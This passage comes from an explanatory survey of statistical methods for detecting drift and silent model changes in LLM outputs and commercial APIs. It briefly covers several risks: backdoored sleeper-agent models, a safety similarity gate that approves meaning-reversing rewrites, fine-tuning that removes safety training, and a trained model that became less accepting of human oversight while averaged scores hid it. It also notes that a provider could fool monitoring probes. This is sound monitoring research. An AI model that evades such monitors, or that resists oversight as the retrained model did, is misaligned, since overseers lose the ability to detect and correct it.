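*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, which Yang presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this idea for detecting drift in user inputs. It compares 8 topological measures with 6 conventional ones on two datasets, using two embedding models. In one scenario, the arrangement of the embeddings changed but their mean did not. The best topological measure, which compares lists of merging distances, reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.782 for MMD, where AUC is the probability that a changed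 window scores higher than an unchanged one. Conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed and the mean barely moved. All methods had only moderate success at detecting changes of style.

An AUC of 0.858 is modest for a monitor. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance and the operator accepted one false alarm per 100 windows, the topological detector would catch about 21% of changed windows and MMD about 11%. If the change lasted and the windows were independent, the first alarm would come after an average of about five windows with the topological detector and nine with MMD.

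Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, found less reason to use persistent homology. Kaleche took windows of 200 documents, mostly newsgroup posts, and changed some of them by making the embeddings less diverse and then restoring their mean and covariance exactly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best summary of the topological result caught 75% of the changed windows, and another common summary caught none. MMD with a suitable bandwidth caught all of them. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of each text's rescaled distance from the centre, also caught all of them and took less than a hundredth of the computing time of persistent homology.

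Reducing MMD's bandwidth from the usual default, the median distance between texts, to a quarter of that distance or less raised its AUC from 0.60 to 1.00. The best bandwidth was roughly the radius of the region in which the embeddings had changed, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements. An operator won't know that radius before a fault occurs, but running MMD with several bandwidths takes little compute. Some of the advantage over MMD that Yang measured might disappear with a different bandwidth.

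### Finding the moment of change

The detectors so far compare a window with a baseline. *Kernel change-point detection* instead searches a whole sequence for the moments at which it changed, which could help an engineer match a shift to a software release. It cuts the sequence into segments and assigns each one a cost. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings*, define the cost of a segment with n embeddings Y as

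C = Σ k(Yᵢ, Yᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Σ k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ),

where the double sum covers all pairs in the segment. The cost is low when the texts in a segment resemble each other. Each cut adds a penalty β, and the algorithm chooses the cuts that minimise the sum of costs and penalties.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives ten answers about dosage and then ten about delivery. Any two answers on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8, and any two on different subjects 0.2. Without a cut, the cost is 9.8. A cut between the subjects lowers it by 6.2, to 3.6, and each further cut lowers it by only 0.2. With any penalty between 0.2 and 6.2, the detector will therefore find the one real change.

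Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez tested the method on documents, where the change points are boundaries between topics. They measured error as the chance of wrongly judging whether two sentences a fixed distance apart belong to the same segment. On 300 Wikipedia documents, the error was 32 to 34%, against 38% for the best earlier method that needs no training labels. On unrelated research abstracts joined end to end, it was 8 to 15%, against 27%. Clean switches of subject are evidently much easier to find than transitions within an ordinary article.

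They also ran a simulation with sentences written by GPT-4.1 on five subjects, including soccer and coffee, but the changes were again changes of subject. In a case study of 391 tweets by Taylor Swift, most of the boundaries matched known phases of her career, although one boundary appeared with only one of the two kernels.

Neighbouring sentences depend on each other, as do several answers to one user. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2025) proved in *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* that the method still finds the right number of changes in a long enough sequence, provided that texts far enough apart are independent and the segments are long enough. The proof requires a high penalty, but the 2026 simulations worked best with a lower one, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them. The method also needs the complete sequence, so in a live service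 it would be more useful for dating a change after an alarm than for raising the alarm.

CHASM, the method from Khamesi and colleagues, processes each text once, as it arrives. It continually re-estimates a matrix that predicts each embedding from the one before, and tracks the matrix's largest eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the sequence depends on its own past and whether it oscillates. Random variation moves the eigenvalues back and forth, so the method raises an alarm when they move in a consistent direction, which indicates a change in the sequence.

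Khamesi and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found. On sequences of newsgroup posts with changing subjects, CHASM scored 0.73 and the next-best method 0.67. On Wikipedia articles, the scores were 0.50 and 0.49. They ran each method with the settings that turned out best, which an operator couldn't know in advance. They measured the time between false alarms only on synthetic data. In live traffic, consecutive answers go to unrelated users, so their order probably carries little information. CHASM may be better suited to long single conversations.

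Milošević and Perovic (2026), in *Change-Point Analysis of Textual Data*, count words in documents and leave embeddings to future work, but their results matter for any service whose traffic is growing. For each month k, they compare a word's count so far with the count expected if the word were spread evenly over all the text:

d(k) = C(k) − [M(k) / M(T)] × C(T).

C is the cumulative count of the word, M the cumulative count of all words, and T the last month. The test finds the month with the largest standardised difference across the chosen words. In simulations of a collection that doubled in size about every two years with no change in word use, the test, calibrated by resampling, raised a false alarm in close to the intended 5% of runs. A rival test that gives every month equal weight did so in 13.5% of runs.

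Milošević and Perovic then searched 68,542 machine-learning abstracts from 2007 to 2025 for changes in the use of "topic", "cluster" and "learn", running nine tests on successively shorter periods. Treating every word as an independent observation would have produced a change in all nine. But words in the same abstract tend to be related, and resampling whole abstracts to allow for this left only four changes. The last was in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. This method, too, needs the complete sequence.

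### From documents to model answers

Only a few studies apply such detectors to model output. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) studies models with hidden behaviour that a trigger can activate. It measures the cosine distance between each answer and the mean of known safe answers, and flags answers whose distance is unusually large. The threshold comes from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, which an operator facing an unknown fault doesn't have.

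*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) tests for unsupported statements by comparing a model's internal states while it processes the prompt with those while it answers. The test counts how many prompt states have another prompt state as their nearest neighbour. If the prompt and answer states came from the same distribution, the two sets would mix. The test performed about as well as kernel methods. However, it looks for faults within single answers, and customers of a commercial model usually can't see its internal states.

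The formulas work on any embeddings, and the lessons about bandwidth, growing volume and dependent words also apply to model answers. The success rates don't carry over as easily, because most of the experiments created drift by changing the texts' subject, while many behavioural shifts only change how the model handles a subject. A detector sensitive to new subjects picks up input drift, which causes false alarms in a monitor of model outputs.

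### A news event that looks like a model change

Suppose a film star praises a weight-loss drug, and questions about such drugs rise from 5% to 15% of the pharmacy's requests. The assistant answers every kind of question exactly as before. Let a be the mean embedding of its answers about weight-loss drugs and b the mean of all its other answers. The overall mean changes from 0.05a + 0.95b to 0.15a + 0.85b, a difference of

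0.10 × (a − b).

Suppose one topic's share of answers rises by 10 percentage points while the model stays the same. The mean output embedding then moves by a tenth of the distance between the mean for that topic and the mean for the rest. If that distance is 0.8, the overall mean moves by 0.08. For embeddings of length 1, random variation typically moves the mean of 10,000 answers by at most 0.01, so a detector based on mean distance would almost certainly raise an alarm.

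The other detectors have the same problem. MMD also rises to only a tenth of its value between the topic and the rest of the output. A classifier that recognises the topic perfectly reaches an AUC of only 0.55, the threshold Evidently AI mentions. If the topic has its own cluster, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0 to about 0.02.

The remedy is the same as for the refusal rates in flu season, and with embeddings it takes three steps:

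1. Sort the baseline prompts into clusters and keep the cluster centres fixed.
2. Assign each new prompt to the nearest centre.
3. Compare the new answers in each cluster with the baseline answers in the same cluster.

It is important to cluster the prompts rather than the answers, since a behavioural shift could move answers from one cluster to another. If w and w′ are a cluster's share of requests before and after, and m and m′ are its mean answer embeddings, the overall movement splits into two parts:

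change in mean = Σ (w′ − w) m + Σ w′ (m′ − m).

The first sum is the effect of input drift between clusters. The second is the change in answers to similar prompts, which is zero in the example. If a model update had also moved the answers about weight-loss drugs by 0.3, it would have added only 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 to the overall movement, less than the news added. The comparison within the cluster would show the full 0.3.

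Comparing means within clusters leaves fewer answers for each comparison. If 10,000 answers fall into 100 equal clusters, chance can move each cluster's mean by up to 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the mean of all answers, and making 100 comparisons makes false alarms more likely. Averaging the differences over all clusters, weighted by their baseline shares, restores the sensitivity to a shift that moves all answers in the same direction.

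Some input drift can also remain inside a cluster, as in flu season. Smaller clusters reduce this problem but shrink the samples further. None of the studies above tested comparisons within prompt clusters, so it's unclear how much input drift would remain in practice.

### What embeddings miss

Even with comparable prompts, an embedding may barely shift when the output changes in a way that matters. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that similarity between embeddings mainly reflects topic and is largely unaffected by negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences about grant funding that differ only by the harmless words "very well" have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

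Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check in a deployed agent system. The check compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The test sets were small and only one person labelled them, but 0.96 is so far above 0.60 that the conclusion about this check seems safe.

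A reversed stance is therefore hard to detect from one answer. Averaging the embeddings of many answers to the same probe prompt makes it easier. A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of √(2 × 0.04), or 0.28. If answers to one prompt normally have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the means of two samples of 100 will typically be about 0.045 apart by chance, so a complete reversal, with a distance of 0.28, would stand out.

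Harmless rewording would stand out even more than a reversal of meaning. In the natural examples that Frias collected, reversals change a word or two, while faithful restatements change most of the words. The restatements moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversals did. An operator who raises the threshold to tolerate a new writing style after an update may therefore miss a reversal.

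The closest evidence on a *wrong fact in fluent prose* comes from tests of changed quantities, such as telling a customer to take a tablet every four hours instead of every six. Frias found that the embedding model in the audited system had AUCs of 0.16 and 0.07 on the two test sets, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it usually rated texts with a wrong quantity as more similar to the original than faithful rewrites were. Changing "must" to "should" gave similar results. The most similar of the 56 harmful rewrites had a similarity score of 0.9997, a distance of about 0.02, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between two samples of 100 answers.

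The embedding sometimes does contain the information. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) reports that negation strongly affects 13 individual dimensions of embeddings from the language model BERT. A distance computed over the whole embedding dilutes this signal among hundreds of other dimensions, but a classifier could learn to use it. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models separated them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Switching to one of these models still didn't make the check work, because natural rewrites don't have equal overlap.

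Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far a slight rise in flattery moves embeddings, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025), which compares model outputs, describes its sentence embeddings as highly sensitive to rhetorical shifts. But Yang's detectors had only moderate success with style, and Evidently AI's had trouble distinguishing neutral reviews from positive ones.

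A rough calculation suggests that a small rise in a stock phrase would be hard to see in the mean embedding. Suppose the share of answers that open with "Great question!" grows from 1% to 4%, and the phrase moves an answer's embedding by 0.2. The mean embedding then moves by 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, while chance can move the mean of 1,000 answers by up to about 0.03. A count of the phrase in the same sample would rise from about 10 to about 40, far more than chance would explain. The count works only if the monitor includes that phrase, so it could miss a model that flatters in different words each time.

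## Experiments that test whether a chosen behaviour has changed

A team that knows which behaviour matters can score it directly instead of waiting for a shift in output embeddings. *RADE* (2026) describes a simple method that sends a fixed set of prompts to the old and new versions of a system and counts how often the outcome switches, for instance from answering to refusing. The count doesn't show whether a switch is an improvement, and it misses any change in what an answer advises.

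Sampling can also make an unchanged model behave differently from one run to the next. If the pharmacy assistant refuses a particular question 30% of the time, two runs will disagree on it 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A test therefore has to compare distributions of outcomes or scores.

### Betting on a behaviour score

Richter and colleagues apply testing by betting to scores of model behaviour. A *behaviour function* scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example on toxicity. The auditor sends each prompt to both the old model and the current one and obtains two scores, b and b′.

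In the earlier betting example, the gambler knew the refusal rates before and after the change. Here nobody knows how the scores will change, so a small neural network φ learns what to bet on. It turns each score into a value between −q and q, where q is less than ½. Training on earlier batches teaches it to give high values to scores typical of the old model and low values to scores typical of the new one. Each pair of answers then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

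S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test raises an alarm when the initial $1 grows to $20. The network bets on each batch before training on it, because otherwise the bet could depend on the batch's result.

Suppose first that ε = 0 and that the network has learned to assign 0.2 to polite answers and −0.2 to toxic ones. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the new model's answer is toxic, by 0.6 if only the old model's answer is toxic, and otherwise stays the same. When nothing has changed, the two kinds of mismatch are equally common, so the bet is fair. If the toxic share has risen from 5% to 15%, the wealth typically grows by 2.7% per prompt and reaches $20 after about 115 prompts, in addition to those the network needed for learning.

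The *tolerance* ε works like a fee on every bet and lets the auditor ignore harmless changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference that any permitted network could find:

distance = max E[φ(b) − φ(b′)].

If this distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 raises the number of prompts needed from 115 to about 480. At 0.03, the reduction from dividing by exp(ε) exceeds the typical gain, and the test will probably never raise an alarm.

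### Models that lost their safety training

Richter and colleagues tried the test without a tolerance on the open models Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on 50,000 unsafe replies to undo its safety training and saved ten checkpoints along the way. They scored the answers with Perspective API, which estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

The test ran 48 times per checkpoint on up to 2,000 prompts, with the false-alarm limit set at 5%. It detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Detecting more distant checkpoints took fewer prompts, often only a few hundred. Comparing the original models with themselves, using different random seeds, raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. This was a favourable case, because the training targeted the behaviour that the test scored.

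They also added random noise to the toxicity scores. The test still reached the same detection rates but needed more prompts. A scorer that consistently rates everything too high also does little harm, because the network can learn to compensate for the bias.

For comparison, an ordinary two-sample test was repeated after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised 4 false alarms in 72 runs, against 1 for the betting test, but this difference is too small to prove much. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) provides stronger evidence. There, a common industry check, which repeats a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

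### How much change to tolerate

Richter and colleagues based their test's tolerance on changes that an operator would consider harmless. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, including its temperature (how randomly it chooses words), moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. They then trained the model on five unrelated groups of tasks, such as mathematics and text classification. All five versions became more toxic, and at that tolerance the test detected each one in all 24 runs.

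The distance to a version of Llama 3 trained to refuse less was 0.076, at the other end of the range. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each model's actual distance from the original. Surprisingly, the most toxic model was one trained on tasks that included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, not the one trained to refuse less.

These numbers are meaningful only within the experiment. For two of the corrupted checkpoints, the estimated distance kept growing as the network received more data, until the data ran out. An operator should therefore measure the harmless change with the same network and sample size that the test will use.

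In their translation experiments, Richter and colleagues scored behaviour with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text. Adding examples to Llama 3 8B's prompt raised its mean score from 0.168 to 0.177, and they set the tolerance at the corresponding distance, 0.0072. They then replaced the model with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the replacement in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples.

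With larger models, the examples raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, which led to a tolerance of 0.0604. Aya 23 35B scored 0.123, almost the same as Llama with examples. The test worked as designed, but in ten runs of up to 600 samples it never detected that an entirely different model had replaced Llama. Llama models sometimes added unnecessary English text to their translations, which may have lowered their scores without examples and so widened the tolerance.

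### Word counts and writing style

A team without a behaviour function can compare general features of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured word count, the share of long words, sentiment, variety of vocabulary and several psychological scores from word lists, such as how analytical or self-assured a text sounds. It also measured *perplexity*, or how poorly the older model GPT-2 predicts the text.

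They compared each feature with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the pharmacy's old answers and 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 0.15. With 11,000 answers in each sample, any gap above about 0.018 is significant at the 5% level.

The texts were invented reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 from each of five OpenAI models. Perplexity distinguished the models in all four pairs tested, with gaps of 0.18 to 0.52. It produced no false alarms in five comparisons of a model with itself, but five is too few to confirm a 5% error rate. Word count and the share of long words worked as well as more complicated features, while the number of common verbs was unreliable.

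Dima and colleagues then replaced a small part of one model's texts with texts from its successor, to imitate an update that arrives while the monitor is collecting answers. These are the shares of comparisons in which the test detected the replacement:

| Feature | Texts per sample | 4% replaced | 3% replaced | 2% replaced | 1% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 11,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
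| Word count | 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| All features, with a stricter threshold | 11,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All features, with a stricter threshold | 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Combining all the features slightly reduced sensitivity, but the operator didn't have to know in advance that word count would work best. A sentence embedding compressed to one number did much worse, failing to detect even a 5% replacement in the larger samples.

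The zeros are suspicious because two independent samples should trigger a 5% test about once in 20 comparisons even if nothing has changed. The collections therefore seem to have shared most of their texts, which removes much of the ordinary variation, so the exact limits may not apply to fresh samples. As a rough check, replacing 1% of the texts reduces the perplexity gap between these two models from 0.365 to 0.0037. By the square law for affected shares, a gap that small becomes significant only with about 280,000 texts in each sample.

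In a final experiment, Dima and colleagues added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B that described it as the saddest model ever, with an instruction to ignore this description. Individual book reviews looked normal, but the mean sentiment over 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, which the test detected easily. A line about the happiest model ever also lowered the mean, to 0.48, so an operator who expected a rise and tested only for one would have missed the change.

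The five OpenAI models are long obsolete and differed greatly from one another, so the results are better evidence that the test can detect a replaced model than that it can detect a small update to a current one.

### Changes outside the chosen trait

A toxicity test won't detect a model that has started to recommend the wrong drug dose in polite language. Richter and colleagues add that their test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never activate.

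Averaging scores across many traits can hide changes in individual traits. In a preliminary run, Kaplan scored a model on seven traits before and after it was trained on harmful advice. The overall score didn't change, although the model had become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight. A shift of 7 points in one of seven equally weighted traits moves the average by only 1 point. Richter and colleagues' test can take several scores at once without averaging them, but it can't yet give each one its own tolerance.

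### Letting a model propose the difference

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, don't choose the trait in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. Group prompts by subject and collect answers to them from both models.
2. Show 20 answers from each model to a language model, which describes in words how they differ.
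3. Give this description to another language model along with a new answer, and ask it to rate from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first model. The rater doesn't know which model wrote the answer.
4. Repeat this with many new answers and test whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance.

The new answers must come from prompts that the proposing model hasn't seen. Suppose two models are identical, and 1,000 unrelated features, such as mentioning a doctor or ending with a question, each occur in 10% of their answers. In a sample of 20 answers from each model, about ten of these features will by chance appear at least five times in one sample and never in the other. The proposing model would find these differences and a test on the same 40 answers would confirm them, but they would disappear in new answers. Pope and colleagues also keep all answers to one prompt together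 when they split the data between proposing and testing, because such answers resemble each other.

To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or somebody interested in acquiring power. Each persona was tested in four runs, and in every run at least one validated description matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects. However, these personas are large changes. The model also expressed some of them only weakly. For example, the persona of an opponent of LGBTQ rights showed in only 10% of the prompt groups.

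The method also found side effects of three common ways to modify a model:

- **Reasoning training.** A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on another model's reasoning stayed on the subject better, as one would expect. It also rejected harmful ideas and supported human oversight more consistently. Of 135 descriptions from one set of prompts, about 108 passed the test.
- **Editing facts.** Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B. Standard yes-or-no personality questions showed almost no effect, but in free text the model drifted towards the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits had the Albanian capital, Tirana, as its answer. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception.
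- **Unlearning.** A version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter showed no validated differences on prompts about personality. When it had to complete sentences from Wikipedia, however, it left more blanks and made more factual errors.

The unlearning result shows that coverage still depends on the prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with prompts from real users. They trained a model to assume that its user was a woman, and two methods for discovering differences missed this because the answers almost never revealed it. The same methods found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One was a rise in the share of answers containing a table, from 0.7% to 13.9%, which a simple count confirmed.

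A validated description may be wrong in some details, since it only has to help the rater tell the models apart. It may also combine several differences. The number of descriptions that pass depends on the rater. For the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with one rater, and 14 and 17 with two others.

### What wider coverage costs

Testing many descriptions creates more opportunities for false discoveries. Pope and colleagues limit these with the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which ranks the p-values of all M descriptions from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

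p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i / M,

and accepts every description up to that rank. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted descriptions should then be false. With 135 descriptions, a single real difference needs a p-value below 0.00037 to pass on its own, instead of 0.05.

Suppose that a correct description lets the rater rank a random pair of answers, one from each model, correctly 62% of the time. By Pope and colleagues' approximation, an 80% chance of confirming the description requires 144 ratings if it is the only one tested and 412 if it is one of 135, because the threshold is then stricter. Testing all 135 takes about 56,000 ratings. The number of descriptions raises this total more than the stricter threshold does.

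Pope and colleagues paid only about $0.09 per description, or roughly $12 for 135, not counting the cost of generating the answers. They recommend the method for audits after a change, not for real-time monitoring. Daily use would also bring back the problem of repeated testing, because each audit of an unchanged model has up to a 5% chance of accepting a false description.

An operator could combine the approaches by running a broad audit once and then using any confirmed difference as the behaviour score in a continuous betting test. The audit would cover more behaviours, and the betting test would control false alarms from then on. Pope and colleagues didn't test this combination.

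### When the scorer or the baseline changes

Most of these tests rely on a scoring model, which its provider may also update without notice. If an AI judge becomes stricter, its biases no longer cancel in a before-and-after comparison, and the pharmacy's answers will seem to get worse even though they haven't changed.

Li addresses this with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals, and a betting test tracks the difference between its scores and the human scores. Because the anchor answers never change, only a change in the judge can move this difference. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or shortly after, the method attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product.

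When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the scoring instructions stricter, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The anchors have to react quickly because a changed judge also distorts the main monitor, which can raise a false alarm about the product before the anchors respond.

The baseline can cause a similar problem. Richter and colleagues avoid it by keeping a copy of the old model running, so the same scorer rates both models' answers at the same time. The prompts can even come from live traffic. A company that hosts its own models can keep such a copy. Once a commercial provider has replaced a model, its customers usually can't run the old one and have to compare new answers with stored ones.

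A stored baseline covers only the prompts that somebody thought to send when it was collected. The auditor also needs to store the answers, not just their scores, so that the current judge can rescore them. In the betting test, the auditor can use each stored answer for only one bet. If the auditor reuses answers, the network can learn accidental features of that sample and win money even though the model hasn't changed, which breaks the guarantee against false alarms. A baseline of 10,000 answers therefore lasts 20 days at 500 prompts a day.

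## Tracking commercial model services from outside

Outsiders can monitor a commercial model by sending test prompts through its *API*, the interface other software uses to call the model, and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Researchers have cut the cost from about a dollar per model per day to less than a dollar per year, but the cheapest methods show only that something has changed, not what.

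### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models were told to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

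Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour isn't a loss of capability. The original test contained only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing.

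A later version of the study, the source of the figures above, mixed 500 primes with 500 composites and still found a drop, so the result didn't depend entirely on the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which probably made their test harder. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The difference between lost capability and changed behaviour may matter little to a company whose product depends on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that changed behaviour can break software built around the old answers even if the capability is still there.

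OpenAI had labelled the two versions as different, so the study compared known releases. Detecting an unannounced change requires repeated checks of a service that is supposed to stay the same.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this purpose in *Model Equality Testing*. They asked a model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, an average of ten times each, and tested whether the continuations came from the same distribution as a reference sample.

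One test for whether a model has changed uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare two samples of its answers. It measures similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token, instead of comparing embeddings. If each word is one token, "Take it with food" and "Take it after food" match in three positions out of four. The test compares only answers to the same prompt. If the model has changed, answers from different samples will match less often than answers from the same sample.

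A *permutation test* can then check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference each time. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models they altered themselves. They changed some by *quantisation*, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save money, and others by *watermarking*, which biases the choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, but it did much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of examples, more than half the time after only 42 training steps.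 This worked even when the examples were computer code and the probes were Wikipedia fragments, which suggests that probes can detect an update even when they are unrelated to its purpose.

In the summer of 2024, researchers audited 31 *endpoints*, addresses at which a company serves a particular model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the original models for comparison. They accepted an endpoint if its output matched the original at either full or 16-bit precision, and 11 endpoints still failed. Each audit cost less than $1. On the Wikipedia task, the output of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

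Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models, so they have to use earlier answers or another supplier's answers as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to resellers that claim to offer official models. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both gave answers that differed significantly from those of the official versions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

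### One letter in, one token out

Collecting whole answers every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day. DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token.

One token is enough because some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 30% to 31%. By the formula for detection delay, a monitor that uses only the chosen tokens would need about 39,000 answers to detect this at one false alarm per 10,000 answers. But the token's log probability changes from −1.20 to −1.17 in every answer.

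Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so comparing two replies isn't enough to tell whether it has. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025 and saw each log probability move around its average. The variation comes from the rounding differences described earlier, which arise because the size of the shared batches depends on how busy the service is and because successive requests may go to different types of chip. Random sampling can't be the cause, because the model calculates log probabilities before it picks a token.

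The method therefore compares averages over two samples of replies:

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the older sample, bᵢ is the average in the newer one, and n is the number of different tokens that appear in either sample. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest value on that list, since its actual log probability can't be higher. If three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the older sample and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the newer one, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and their mean, S, is 0.2. A permutation test on the replies then gives the p-value.

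To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built *TinyChange*, a benchmark that produces 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to badly damaged, by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with up to 8 billion weights and simulated other customers' traffic to create realistic variation. With ten replies per sample, their method reached an AUC of 0.915. Testing the models on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and Model Equality Testing reached 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two results overlap widely, so the accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain than the difference in cost.

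At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost about $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers one reply an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. Collecting a complete new sample of ten replies every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each 24 replies with the 24 before them. To raise an alarm, S had to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also be above 1.0. They found 37 suspected changes:

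| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Total monitoring time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
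| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

At the overall rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, so they seem to have been more stable than average. DeepSeek had no changes, but about a month of monitoring one endpoint is too little to judge its stability. All but three of the changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

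The alarm rule was deliberately insensitive. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means that a token has become 2.7 times more or less likely, and S had to reach that level on average across all the listed tokens. The benchmark shows that the method can detect much smaller changes, but the threshold in the field study was too high to flag them, so the true number of changes could be much higher than 37.

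The method also depends on the providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which made each probe more expensive. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and keep returning the old response, although inconsistencies elsewhere might expose this.

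### Prompts with two equally likely answers

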